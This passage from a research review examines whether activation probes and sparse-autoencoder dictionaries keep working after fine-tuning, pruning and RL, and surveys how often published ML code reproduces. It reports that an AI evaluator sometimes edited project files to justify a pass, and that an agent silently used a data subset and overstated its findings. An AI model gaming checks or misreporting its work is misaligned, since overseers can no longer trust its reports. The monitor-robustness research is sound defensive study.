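Other experiments found much larger losses, including in models trained directly from the one the probe was made for. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed an OLMo 3 model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Each of their prompts lists several names, each paired with a task, and the model has to give the task for one of the names. The probe predicts the right answer from the model's activations. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training, while that of a probe refitted at each step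 fell to 0.792.

So refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest could be because the information became harder to extract with a linear probe, or because some of it disappeared. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the two curves can't separate a change of direction from a loss of information. They studied a single training run, and the paper's released package lacks the raw data for their step-by-step reinforcement-learning results.

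*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) covers more kinds of update. Duan trained probes for four properties on two small chat models, froze them and tested them after 12 kinds of change to the models, at six layers and with five training samples each. This gave 2,520 tests, excluding versions that weren't available. Duan counted a loss of at least 0.05 in AUC as a big drop.

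| Change to the model | Share of tests with a big drop |
|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the weights in fewer bits) | 0.8% to 3.3%, depending on the method |
| LoRA (training a small addition to the weights) | 43% |
| QLoRA (training such an addition on a quantised model) | 54% |

The property being probed mattered almost as much as the update. Probes for personal information had big drops in 57% of tests, and probes for refusal in 8%. Refitting usually solved the problem, restoring a median of 98% of the lost AUC in 42 tests. Duan also tried repairing probes by fitting a map between the old and updated models' activations on unlabelled prompts, much as Alpman and Altun did. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, though the standard was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The personal-information probes, however, returned almost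 exactly to their original level.

Training a model to change what a probe detects can be especially damaging to the probe's performance. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to change their beliefs and behaviour. They then applied truth probes from the unmodified models to statements about whether people, companies and other things exist. On Qwen3-14B, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 when they trained the chat model directly. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, it fell only to 0.82.

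The fall on Qwen may partly reflect a change in the model's beliefs rather than an error in the probe. After this training, the model assigned a 55% probability to Harry Potter being real, up from 1%, so a truth probe that scores statements about fictional characters as true may be measuring the model's beliefs accurately.

The results from pretraining look more encouraging at first. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on early checkpoints to predict which test questions a model would answer correctly, then applied them to later checkpoints of the same run. On OLMo 3 7B, a probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the end of pretraining. On Apertus-8B, the AUC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by step 2,627,000, while a new probe trained at that later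 step reached 0.786.

These probes were small transformers that took in activations from every layer. The linear probes in the same study scored about 0.58 even on the checkpoint they were trained for, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long linear probes last. The transformer probes may also have learned mainly which questions are hard, and question difficulty changes slowly during training. When Liu and colleagues added noise to a model's weights, the model's average score dropped from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's prediction dropped only from 0.52 to 0.46.

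### What separates the good cases from the bad

Shared ancestry can let a frozen probe work without conversion, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will work. All of Duan's updated models shared their ancestry with the original model.

The amount of training only partly explains how well old probes work on new models. Some of the reinforcement-learning checkpoints Tsatsos examined had barely changed from their base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe got steadily worse as training continued. But DeepSeek's heavy distillation did almost no harm to Tsatsos's probes, while much smaller LoRA updates often damaged Duan's. Duan included fragile properties such as personal information, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since Duan's counts imply that at least half of the harmfulness probes' fine-tuning tests also ended in a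 big drop.

The two experiments take activations from different positions, which may explain part of the conflict. Duan used the final token of a prompt in chat format, and Tsatsos used the last eight tokens of plain text. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a frozen probe still separated harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning when it used activations from the request itself. At the last token of the chat template, the separation weakened along with the model's tendency to refuse. Refitted probes showed the same contrast, so retraining at that token wouldn't have fixed the weaker separation. Token position can't explain the whole conflict, because Duan found even larger losses in a small test with activations from the model's response.

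The type of label has a clearer effect. Labels for whether a request is harmful or a mathematics problem is hard depend mostly on the text, which stays the same when the model changes. The correct labels can change if the probe predicts whether a model will flatter the user, because that depends on the model. Liu and colleagues' labels also describe behaviour, but neighbouring checkpoints of one model probably succeed and fail on many of the same questions.

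An alarm threshold can need resetting even when only the kind of text changes. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from another dataset. On XSTest, the false alarm rate was 31% for converted probes and 27% for probes trained on the new model.

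When they set the threshold on 125 harmless XSTest prompts instead, the false-alarm rate on the other 125 was about 5%. The converted probes then caught 81% of the unsafe prompts, and the newly trained ones caught 86%. Recalibrating this way is easy because it needs only harmless examples, but a user still needs harmful ones to measure how many the probe misses.

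## Experiments that apply dictionaries to changed models

Retraining a dictionary takes much more work than retraining a probe. Lieberum and colleagues made the Gemma Scope dictionaries with more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so it makes sense to try an old dictionary on a new model before making another. Researchers have tried this after instruction tuning, pruning and further fine-tuning. They usually measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the new model's activations, not whether its labels are still right.

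### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a base model into a chat model. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the first well-known test of whether dictionaries still work after this training. For Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, they trained one dictionary on the base model and another on its chat version, both at a middle layer of the residual stream, and then applied each dictionary to the other model.

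They used the same score as SAE Bench, the share of the prediction loss that a dictionary recovers. The chat version of Mistral-7B had a loss of 1.70 normally, 10.37 with the activations set to zero, and 1.80 with the base model's dictionary in place:

(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 98.85%

The dictionary trained on the chat model itself recovered 99.01%.

These two scores understate the gap between the dictionaries. Zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that even a poor dictionary scores well. One that raised the loss to 2.50 would still have recovered 91%. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the zeroed model is an unrealistic baseline, and their other measurements show a wider gap. The FVU on the chat model was 0.39 for the base dictionary and 0.31 for the native one, and the base dictionary used 126 active features per token, compared with 101 for the native one.

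Both sets of figures also exclude activations with unusually large values, most of which come from the start-of-text marker and line breaks. These make up less than 1% of all activations, but neither dictionary could reconstruct the other model's large activations, and errors in them spread to later tokens.

On Gemma v1 2B, the dictionaries didn't transfer. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the model's weights, which had changed more than usual between the base and chat versions. That explanation rests on one model, but if it holds, comparing the two sets of weights would be an easy check before reusing a dictionary.

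Lieberum and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B, using 1,024 responses written by the chat model. The base model's dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as dictionaries trained on the chat model, but the gap between them was larger on FVU. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mostly changes the strength of old features and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, a base dictionary without the new features would fall further behind on FVU than on prediction loss. The missing features could still be the important ones for a researcher studying what makes a chat model different.

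#### How much of the loss comes from the text

Most dictionaries are trained on web text, while chat models usually process conversations, so a dictionary's quality can drop because of the change in text as well as the change in model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately. They trained Top-k dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) got about 5% worse when they switched the base model's input from web text to conversations, and another 2% to 3% worse when they switched to the chat model.

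So most of the total loss of 7% to 8% came from the text. A user who compares FVU on a chat model's conversations with the maker's published figure for web text could easily blame the wrong cause. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite having a quarter of the training data. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in that family's pretraining data.

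A newer Qwen model gave a much worse result. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied a Qwen-Scope dictionary for the base version of Qwen3 1.7B to the chat version, and the dictionary explained only half of the variance on 549 test items. An earlier check had given 82%, but it used activations from the wrong layer. A good reconstruction score therefore can't confirm that a dictionary is applied at the right layer. The paper relied instead on a causal test, in which changing the chosen features at the correct layer flipped the outcome in all 30 cases.

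#### Topping up an old dictionary

Kissane and colleagues also repaired the base Mistral dictionary by training it further on the chat model's activations. This took 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a dictionary trained from scratch. The updated dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as the one trained from scratch, with fewer active features, and it no longer failed on the very large activations. This was their first attempt, and they hadn't tuned the settings. They didn't check whether the updated dictionary's features were as easy to interpret.

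### Pruning

Pruning reduces the computing resources a model needs by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. It would remove a weight of 1 with inputs of around 2, which scores 2, before a weight of 0.1 with inputs of around 50, which scores 5.

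Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half of the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They then compared the released dictionaries with new ones trained on the pruned models. In the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma, the old dictionary left slightly more variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.133 against 0.117), but it raised the model's loss by 0.11, compared with 0.17 for the new one. A dictionary trained on the pruned model should have had the advantage, so the new one may have been trained less well.

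The old dictionary did worse elsewhere in the layer. Its FVU was 0.20 on the attention output and 0.37 on the MLP output, compared with 0.14 and 0.25 for the new dictionary. Gupte and colleagues also pruned the old dictionary itself. Removing a quarter of its weights left its FVU on the residual stream unchanged.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested Google's released dictionaries on models pruned by both methods. It also measured each model's perplexity, a score for how badly the model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 64 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

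| Model | Pruning | FVU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable on Wanda-pruned models, at least at moderate levels of pruning. The FVU figures support this, but the perplexities show that FVU is a poor measure of whether the model still works. A pruned Gemma 3 model had a perplexity of over a million, which is worse than guessing at random from its vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, yet the dictionary still explained 92% of the variance in its activations. In a more realistic case, with 30% of Gemma 2 2B's weights removed by Wanda, the FVU was 0.283 and the perplexity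 was 489, compared with 410 before pruning. The unpruned figure is itself oddly high, perhaps because the test texts were short.

The FVU of 0.011 is much lower than the 0.367 for the dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues trained on the same unpruned model. Scaling is one likely reason. They standardised every activation entry before training their dictionaries, and on raw activations a few very large entries can determine the FVU. Suppose an activation has two entries, with variances of 99 and 1. A dictionary that rebuilds the first perfectly and always returns the average for the second has an FVU of 1/100, or 0.01. If both entries were standardised first, the same dictionary would have an FVU of 0.5. FVU figures are therefore comparable only when the scaling is the same.

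### Earlier checkpoints and other models

A developer might want one dictionary for a whole training run. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) made something close to this, a dictionary that covers 32 checkpoints, but they fitted it to weights instead of activations. These weights form the readout, the final table that turns a model's last activations into a score for every possible next token. Each token has one set of feature strengths for the entire run, and each feature has a separate direction at every checkpoint.

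On Pythia-160M, from a family of small models with public checkpoints, this dictionary reconstructed checkpoints left out of the fitting nearly as well as those included. The result may not hold for an ordinary dictionary, which has only one direction per feature, because the readout in the Pythia models reorganised sharply between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo 2 7B, most features emerged late, so a dictionary made early in that run would lack them.

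He, Shen and colleagues chose a shared dictionary because separately trained dictionaries number their features independently, and matching them afterwards is error-prone. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders, which are shared dictionaries of activations for a base model and its chat version. They let researchers follow a concept from one model to the other. But training a crosscoder takes activations from both models, so it can't be trained until the successor exists and can't replace the reuse of an old release.

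In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map with an offset between the residual streams of models of different sizes, and used it to transfer a dictionary's weights. A developer could then do the compute-intensive training on a small model and transfer the result to a larger one.

### Changes in which features are active

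A dictionary can rebuild a changed model's activations well while using quite different features from those it uses for the original model. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through base and chat models and selected the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. For each of these tokens, they measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both models by the number active in either.

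The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The dictionaries had 100 active features per token, so the models shared about 67 of them at a ratio of 0.5 and about 18 at a ratio of 0.1. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They think fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones.

They tested refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For the base model and the chat model separately, they listed the 64 features whose activity was most elevated on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined each list into a single direction and removed that direction from the chat model's activations. Removing the chat direction reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base direction reduced it only to about 70%. The features that control refusal in the chat model were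 already in the base model's dictionary, but a search of the base model would have missed nearly all of them.

Chopra found a similar contrast after fine-tuning the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on single tasks. After 2,000 examples of logical inference, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to the originals, but the feature strengths had a similarity of 0.557. Both changed less at the earlier layer 7, with similarities of 0.996 and 0.874. Chopra argues that because the dictionary stayed frozen, any change in its features must reflect a real change in the model.

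A large change in the features doesn't necessarily mean a large change in the model. For example, a toy dictionary might have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and keep only its largest entry. For the activation (0.9, 3), the entries before the cut-off are 0.9, 3 and 2.94, so only the second is active. For (1.1, 3), they are 1.1, 3 and 3.06, so only the third is active. The cosine similarity is 0.998 between the two activations but 0 between their feature strengths. Any dictionary with a cut-off can magnify small differences like this, including the Top-k dictionaries used to calculate the overlap ratios for feature drift.

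A useful control would be to add random noise of the same size as the change from fine-tuning and measure how far the feature similarity falls. If it also fell to 0.56, Chopra's result would mostly reflect the dictionary's sensitivity. The refusal experiment is stronger evidence of drift, because the features it identified had a large effect on the model's behaviour.

### Whether the labels still hold

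FVU can't detect a wrong label because it is calculated without using the labels. Shuffling every label in a dictionary would leave its FVU unchanged.

Suppose a feature is labeled "news reports of violent crime" and is active only on those reports in the base model, but after instruction tuning the same direction is active on any request the model is about to refuse, including requests for help with malware or tax fraud. The dictionary would still reconstruct the activations as accurately as before, because the feature's direction and activation strength would still be correct. But anyone relying on the label would wrongly conclude that the model represents a request about tax fraud as violent crime.

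*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard method for testing a feature's label. Researchers collect 50 passages on which the feature is active and 50 on which it isn't, then give a language model only the label and ask it to predict which passages are which. The label's score is the share of correct predictions. In the example, the label would score 100% on the base model. If 30 of the 50 active passages from the chat model were about malware or tax fraud, the language model would get those wrong and the label would score 70%. Repeating the test on a successor model requires only fresh passages and activations.

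Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment comes close to such a test, but it compares the inputs that activate features in the two models and doesn't rescore the labels. Of the 64 features most specific to harmful requests in the chat model, 59 weren't on the base model's list, which suggests that labels for safety-related features are especially likely to go out of date.

Researchers often reuse old labels on changed models. Chopra used Neuronpedia's labels to describe the features that fine-tuning disturbed most. At layer 22, features about computer code were the largest group after training on logical inference (four of ten features) and on mathematics (five of twenty), though neither task involved programming. Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated abilities. However, the groups are small, and the labels may be too narrow, since a feature labelled as code might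 also respond to symbols and layout in general. Scoring the labels on the fine-tuned model would help distinguish these explanations.

Papers can also cite earlier transfer results instead of running a new check. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies base-model Gemma Scope dictionaries to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, citing Kissane and colleagues and Lieberum and colleagues as justification. Those two studies tested reconstruction and prediction loss, so they support using the dictionaries to rebuild activations but not relying on their labels.

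### Comparisons with partly random dictionaries

A dictionary that transfers well is useful only if it described the original model properly. There is no agreed way to check this, as Lieberum and colleagues noted when they released Gemma Scope. Korznikov and colleagues, the same six researchers who wrote *Feature Drift*, tested whether the usual scores are good enough to check it.

The researchers began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained dictionaries with 3,200 entries, about 20 of them active at a time, to match the data. They counted a true feature as found if at least one entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

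When features were equally common, a Top-k dictionary found 99.9% of them. Three other designs, including the JumpReLU type used in Gemma Scope, explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found three out of 3,200. In a more realistic version with common and rare features, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k found 43% of the features, while the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

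These recovery rates may not apply to real models. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for the experiment's 100 dimensions and 0.02 for the 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. The artificial features therefore overlapped more than random directions in a real model would, which makes them harder to separate. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that real features are correlated with one another, which would make the real problem harder. The experiment still shows that a dictionary can explain 70% of the variance while missing nearly every true feature.

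#### Results on real activations

For real models there is no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, so only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** a random direction determines which inputs activate each entry, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
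- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

On Gemma 2 2B, a normal JumpReLU dictionary explained 85% of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, the version with a frozen decoder 58%, and the version with a frozen encoder 60%. Label scores for BatchTopK dictionaries averaged 0.90 for the normal version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The RAVEL test measures whether changing a dictionary's features can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others, such as its language. The normal BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.72 to 0.74, the soft-frozen version up to 0.78, and the fully frozen ones around 0.6.

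Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. The soft-frozen results support this less strongly than they appear to, because a direction can change a lot while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. A direction that starts at right angles to some concept can end up with a similarity of 0.6 to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which is a large change in a space where unrelated directions have a similarity of about 0.02.

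The fully frozen versions are closer to random and did clearly worse on variance and on RAVEL. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had label scores above 0.7. The frozen decoder matched the normal dictionary at predicting a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the single best feature. Both scored 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of random entries, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

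Some results in the same paper favor dictionaries. Training improves on truly random directions, and the Top-k design can recover true features almost perfectly under simple conditions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest using the frozen versions as a minimum standard for new designs to beat.

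The same standard would be useful for transfer experiments. A frozen decoder's directions are random, so they contain nothing specific to the base model that instruction tuning could make outdated. If such a dictionary lost as little reconstruction accuracy as a trained one when moved to the chat model, good reconstruction there would be weak evidence that the two models share features. The refusal experiment could use this comparison too, because a search through 65,536 random directions might also find 64 whose combination controls refusal.

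### Agreement between random seeds

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers set by a seed. If dictionaries describe real parts of a model, two that differ only in their seeds should contain mostly the same features. To test this, EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models, trained pairs of dictionaries with different seeds on the same data in the same order. It then used an algorithm to match each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity.

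The feature pairs fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common. Closely matched features tended to activate in similar contexts and have similar labels. On Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, only about 30% of features had a close match. Agreement was higher for smaller models and smaller dictionaries. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the main failures of sparse autoencoders.

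Borobia and colleagues found much lower agreement, between 1.1% and 3.9%. They counted two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their similarity was at least 0.7. They also trained their dictionaries on 1.5 million tokens, compared with 8 billion in EleutherAI's Pythia experiments, so the dictionaries may not have converged.

Yet when they compared dictionaries trained on the original and lightly pruned models, 50% to 80% of the features matched. They take this to mean that most features survive light pruning, but a shared random seed is a more likely explanation. It would otherwise be strange for a dictionary to match one from a different model far better than another from the same model. Their comparisons between models use one seed as the reference, so both dictionaries presumably began with the same random directions, and Korznikov and colleagues observed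 that directions tend to stay near their starting points during training.

This would also explain why rare features survived pruning better than common ones, the result Borobia and colleagues found most striking. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. A rarely active feature gets few updates in training, so it would hardly move from its starting point in either dictionary. Repeating the comparison with a different seed for each model would show which explanation is right.

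A dictionary can still be useful if training with a different seed produces different features. Borobia and colleagues expect this disagreement, because the same activations can have many equally good sparse descriptions. Someone who wants to detect a concept needs one feature that tracks it reliably, even if another dictionary would divide things up differently. The disagreement matters more for claims that a model contains a certain number of features, or that it has no feature for a given concept.

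The disagreement between seeds gives maintainers a reason to continue training an old dictionary instead of starting a new one. At 30% agreement, a team that retrained from a new seed would have to write new labels for about 70% of the features, even if the model hadn't changed. Continuing to train the old dictionary, as Kissane and colleagues did with Mistral, keeps the feature numbering, so the team could start from the old labels and test them on the new model.

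## Attempts to rerun published code

Anyone who wants to refit an old probe or continue training an old dictionary first has to get its code working. Studies of whether published code works measure different kinds of failure: promised code that was never posted, dead links, code that doesn't run, and code that runs but gives different results from those in the paper.

### Surveys of machine learning and computer science

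Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Based on what the papers state, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, covered 55,377 papers from five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2025, and also tried to download their code. By their counts, about 49% of the 2024 papers led to training or test code, compared with the 69% that Coakley and colleagues found for that year. Some of the gap is probably code that authors promised but never posted, although the two studies share only three conferences and Coakley and colleagues leave out theoretical papers. About a fifth of the repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded contained neither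 training nor test code, and some had only a short description file.

Hicsonmez and colleagues report that code sharing fell at all five conferences in 2025. Their tables support this for training code, which fell from 47% to 36% of papers at NeurIPS, but the share of papers with any code hardly changed at ICLR and ICML. For probes and dictionaries, the loss of training code matters more, because a user with a new model has to train new ones.

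It is harder to tell how many links have stopped working. Hicsonmez and colleagues used a language model to identify links to code, and they could download nothing from about 30% of those in 2025 papers. The figure for 2021 papers was 27%, so age can't be the main cause. Some of the links probably never led to code. The number of NeurIPS papers without any web links fell from 684 in 2023 to two in 2024, which suggests that a standard form containing links had been added to every paper. The language model may have mistaken some of those for links to code.

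Far fewer links are dead when people identify them by hand. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (Alrashedy and Binjahlan, 2023) found 309 links to repositories belonging to a paper's own authors, and only four were unavailable in 2021. Most of these repositories were a few years old at most, and GitHub doesn't promise to keep them permanently, but dead links seem to be a minor problem in the first years after publication.

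*Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg and Proebsting, 2016) is the best-known test of whether research code works. Students tried to build the software from 601 papers, which means turning its source code into a working program. They succeeded for 32.3% of papers within 30 minutes and for 48.3% with unlimited time. The figure rises to 54.0% when it includes code that only the authors said would build. These are percentages of the papers whose results depended on code, including papers whose authors didn't supply it, so they reflect both how often code was shared and how often it could be built.

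A failed build can also be the tester's mistake, so one person's failure to build a program is weak evidence that it can't be built. In Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"*, volunteers rechecked the study's classifications. They list 34 systems that did build after the study had reported that they didn't, and only two confirmed failures. These numbers don't give a corrected rate, because another 63 reported failures had no recheck and people probably rechecked the systems they expected to work.

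Collberg and Proebsting asked authors whether the released code was the version behind the paper, though they didn't check whether the software produced the published results. Of the 177 who answered, 83% said it was the right version, 12% said it wasn't but they could supply the right one, and 4.5% said the right version was no longer available. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) quotes a user who couldn't run a paper's code and guessed that the authors had changed the code without uploading the changes.

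Evidence on whether the results match is thin. Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64% of the empirical papers from 2024 are reproducible, but they didn't run any of them. They used success rates from an earlier study led by Odd Erik Gundersen, one of their own number: 86% for papers with open code and data, and 33% for papers with open data only. In 2024, 64% of papers were in the first group and 27% in the second:

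0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64

The 86% is six successes in seven attempts, and the 33% is five in 15. A 95% confidence interval for six in seven is about 49% to 97%, so the estimate is better evidence of how many papers share code than of how many results can be reproduced.

### Thirty interpretability projects

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) ran the code of 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an AI agent replicated known results, such as how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In another ten, the agent investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were repositories that human researchers had released with their papers.

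Bai and colleagues built an evaluator called MechEvalAgent on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It works through each project in stages:

1. It compares the plan, the code and the conclusions, and notes where they disagree.
2. It runs the code block by block and records errors.
3. A fresh session repeats the experiment from the plan and the code, without seeing the original report.
4. Another agent compares the new results with the old ones.
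5. The evaluator tests whether the finding also holds for a new model or new inputs.

Each stage ends in a list of pass-or-fail checks. Bai and colleagues ran the whole evaluation three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed every time.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, results and conclusions were consistent with each other. Most reproducibility failures came from running the code. Common causes were model-loading errors, missing packages and other software setup problems, and wrongly shaped tensors (arrays of numbers, such as the activations for several prompts). Shape errors often arose in code that handled the residual stream or attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module.

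#### The human-written repositories

The human researchers' code did only slightly better than the agents'.

| | Agent replications | Open-ended agent projects | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects that passed the check for error bars or significance tests | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Evaluator's agreement with a human expert | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
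| Average time for a human to evaluate one project | 1.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

At least eight of the ten human repositories must have failed at least one reproducibility check. Bai and colleagues don't report this number separately, but they found that over 90% of all 30 projects failed at least one. That is at least 28 projects, so at most two passed every check.

Two of the repositories had faults that would stop a later user. One, for a paper on removing a concept from a language model, lacks the evaluation code for training the probes and for the attacks that test whether the concept is gone. The attack code would have to be written again. The other, for a paper on how models keep track of what characters in a story believe, includes a notebook (a file that mixes code with results) that doesn't open because a closing bracket is missing, which may take minutes to fix.

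All the failures to generalise to new models or inputs were in the human researchers' repositories. Bai and colleagues think this is partly because the researchers' demonstration code often suits only one architecture, whereas Bai's team had kept the agents' tasks general.

These ten repositories aren't a representative sample of the field. David Bau co-authored seven of the ten papers and helped create nnsight, a widely used interpretability library. His group may well release better code than average.

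#### What one failed check means

The "over 90%" figure sounds worse than it is, because each project had so many chances to fail. There are ten reproducibility checks, or 11 for a project with a demonstration. If a project had a 79% chance of passing each of ten checks, and the checks were independent, its chance of passing all ten would be

0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.09

About 91% of projects would fail at least once, even though most checks passed. Requiring a pass in all three runs raises the failure rate further. When Bai and colleagues used a majority vote of the three runs instead, more checks passed and agreement with the human experts rose to 89.4%.

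Some of the checks also have little to do with whether a result is reproducible. One fails a project for repeating code that could have been put in a function. The evaluator and the human experts agreed on that check only 30% to 40% of the time.

A project fails another check if a rerun gives a number more than 5% away from the original. In one replication, about how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 and the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the evaluator used all of them. The check revealed a real fault in the report, but correcting it strengthened the result. In another replication, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, though the components it had identified reproduced −4.2% of the model's behaviour. That conclusion was wrong, but counting failed checks gives the error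 no more weight than repeated code.

A passed check isn't proof either. Bai and colleagues observed that the evaluator tended to avoid giving negative feedback, and in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. Three coauthors served as the human experts, with only one assigned to each project. They found 87 failures. The evaluator caught 67 of these and found 51 others that the experts had missed.

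The most useful result for anyone choosing an old release is that reading a repository doesn't reliably show whether it works. When the evaluator could only read the report or the repository and couldn't run code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%, and it judged too many projects to have failed. Running a human-written repository with an agent took about an hour, a third of the time a person needed.

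### Repairing "Competition of Mechanisms"

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), by students and staff at the University of Amsterdam, repeats a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues of what a model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model can continue with the fact (Apple) or copy the false statement (Google). Ortu and colleagues had found that a few attention heads largely determine which answer GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B give.

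The original code was public, but its experiments were spread over several branches (parallel versions) of the repository, and many scripts needed significant changes before they ran. Dotsinski and colleagues merged the branches, fixed errors that had produced mismatched results, and rewrote the R plotting scripts in Python.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found a fault in the data that would not have triggered an error message. Ortu and colleagues said they had kept only prompts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. But Pythia's first choice was correct for 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts, and GPT-2 small's for only 5,179. Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the prompts and filtered them again for each model, which left 6,098 for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia.

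After these repairs to the faulty code and badly filtered dataset, the main findings held for both models, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the paper because its scripts didn't run. Ortu and colleagues had also claimed that the fact is stored at the position of the subject ("iPhone"), but for Pythia neither the new results nor the original ones support this.

Dotsinski and colleagues used the repaired code to test whether the findings extended to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its heads were much less specialised. One head contributed heavily to copying the false statement, while several contributed to the factual answer. They also found that changing the selected heads in GPT-2 small had little effect for subjects that were rare in the original data, where over half the examples concerned vehicles or computers and electronics. A user who applied the original method to a new model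 or topic without testing it first could have been misled.

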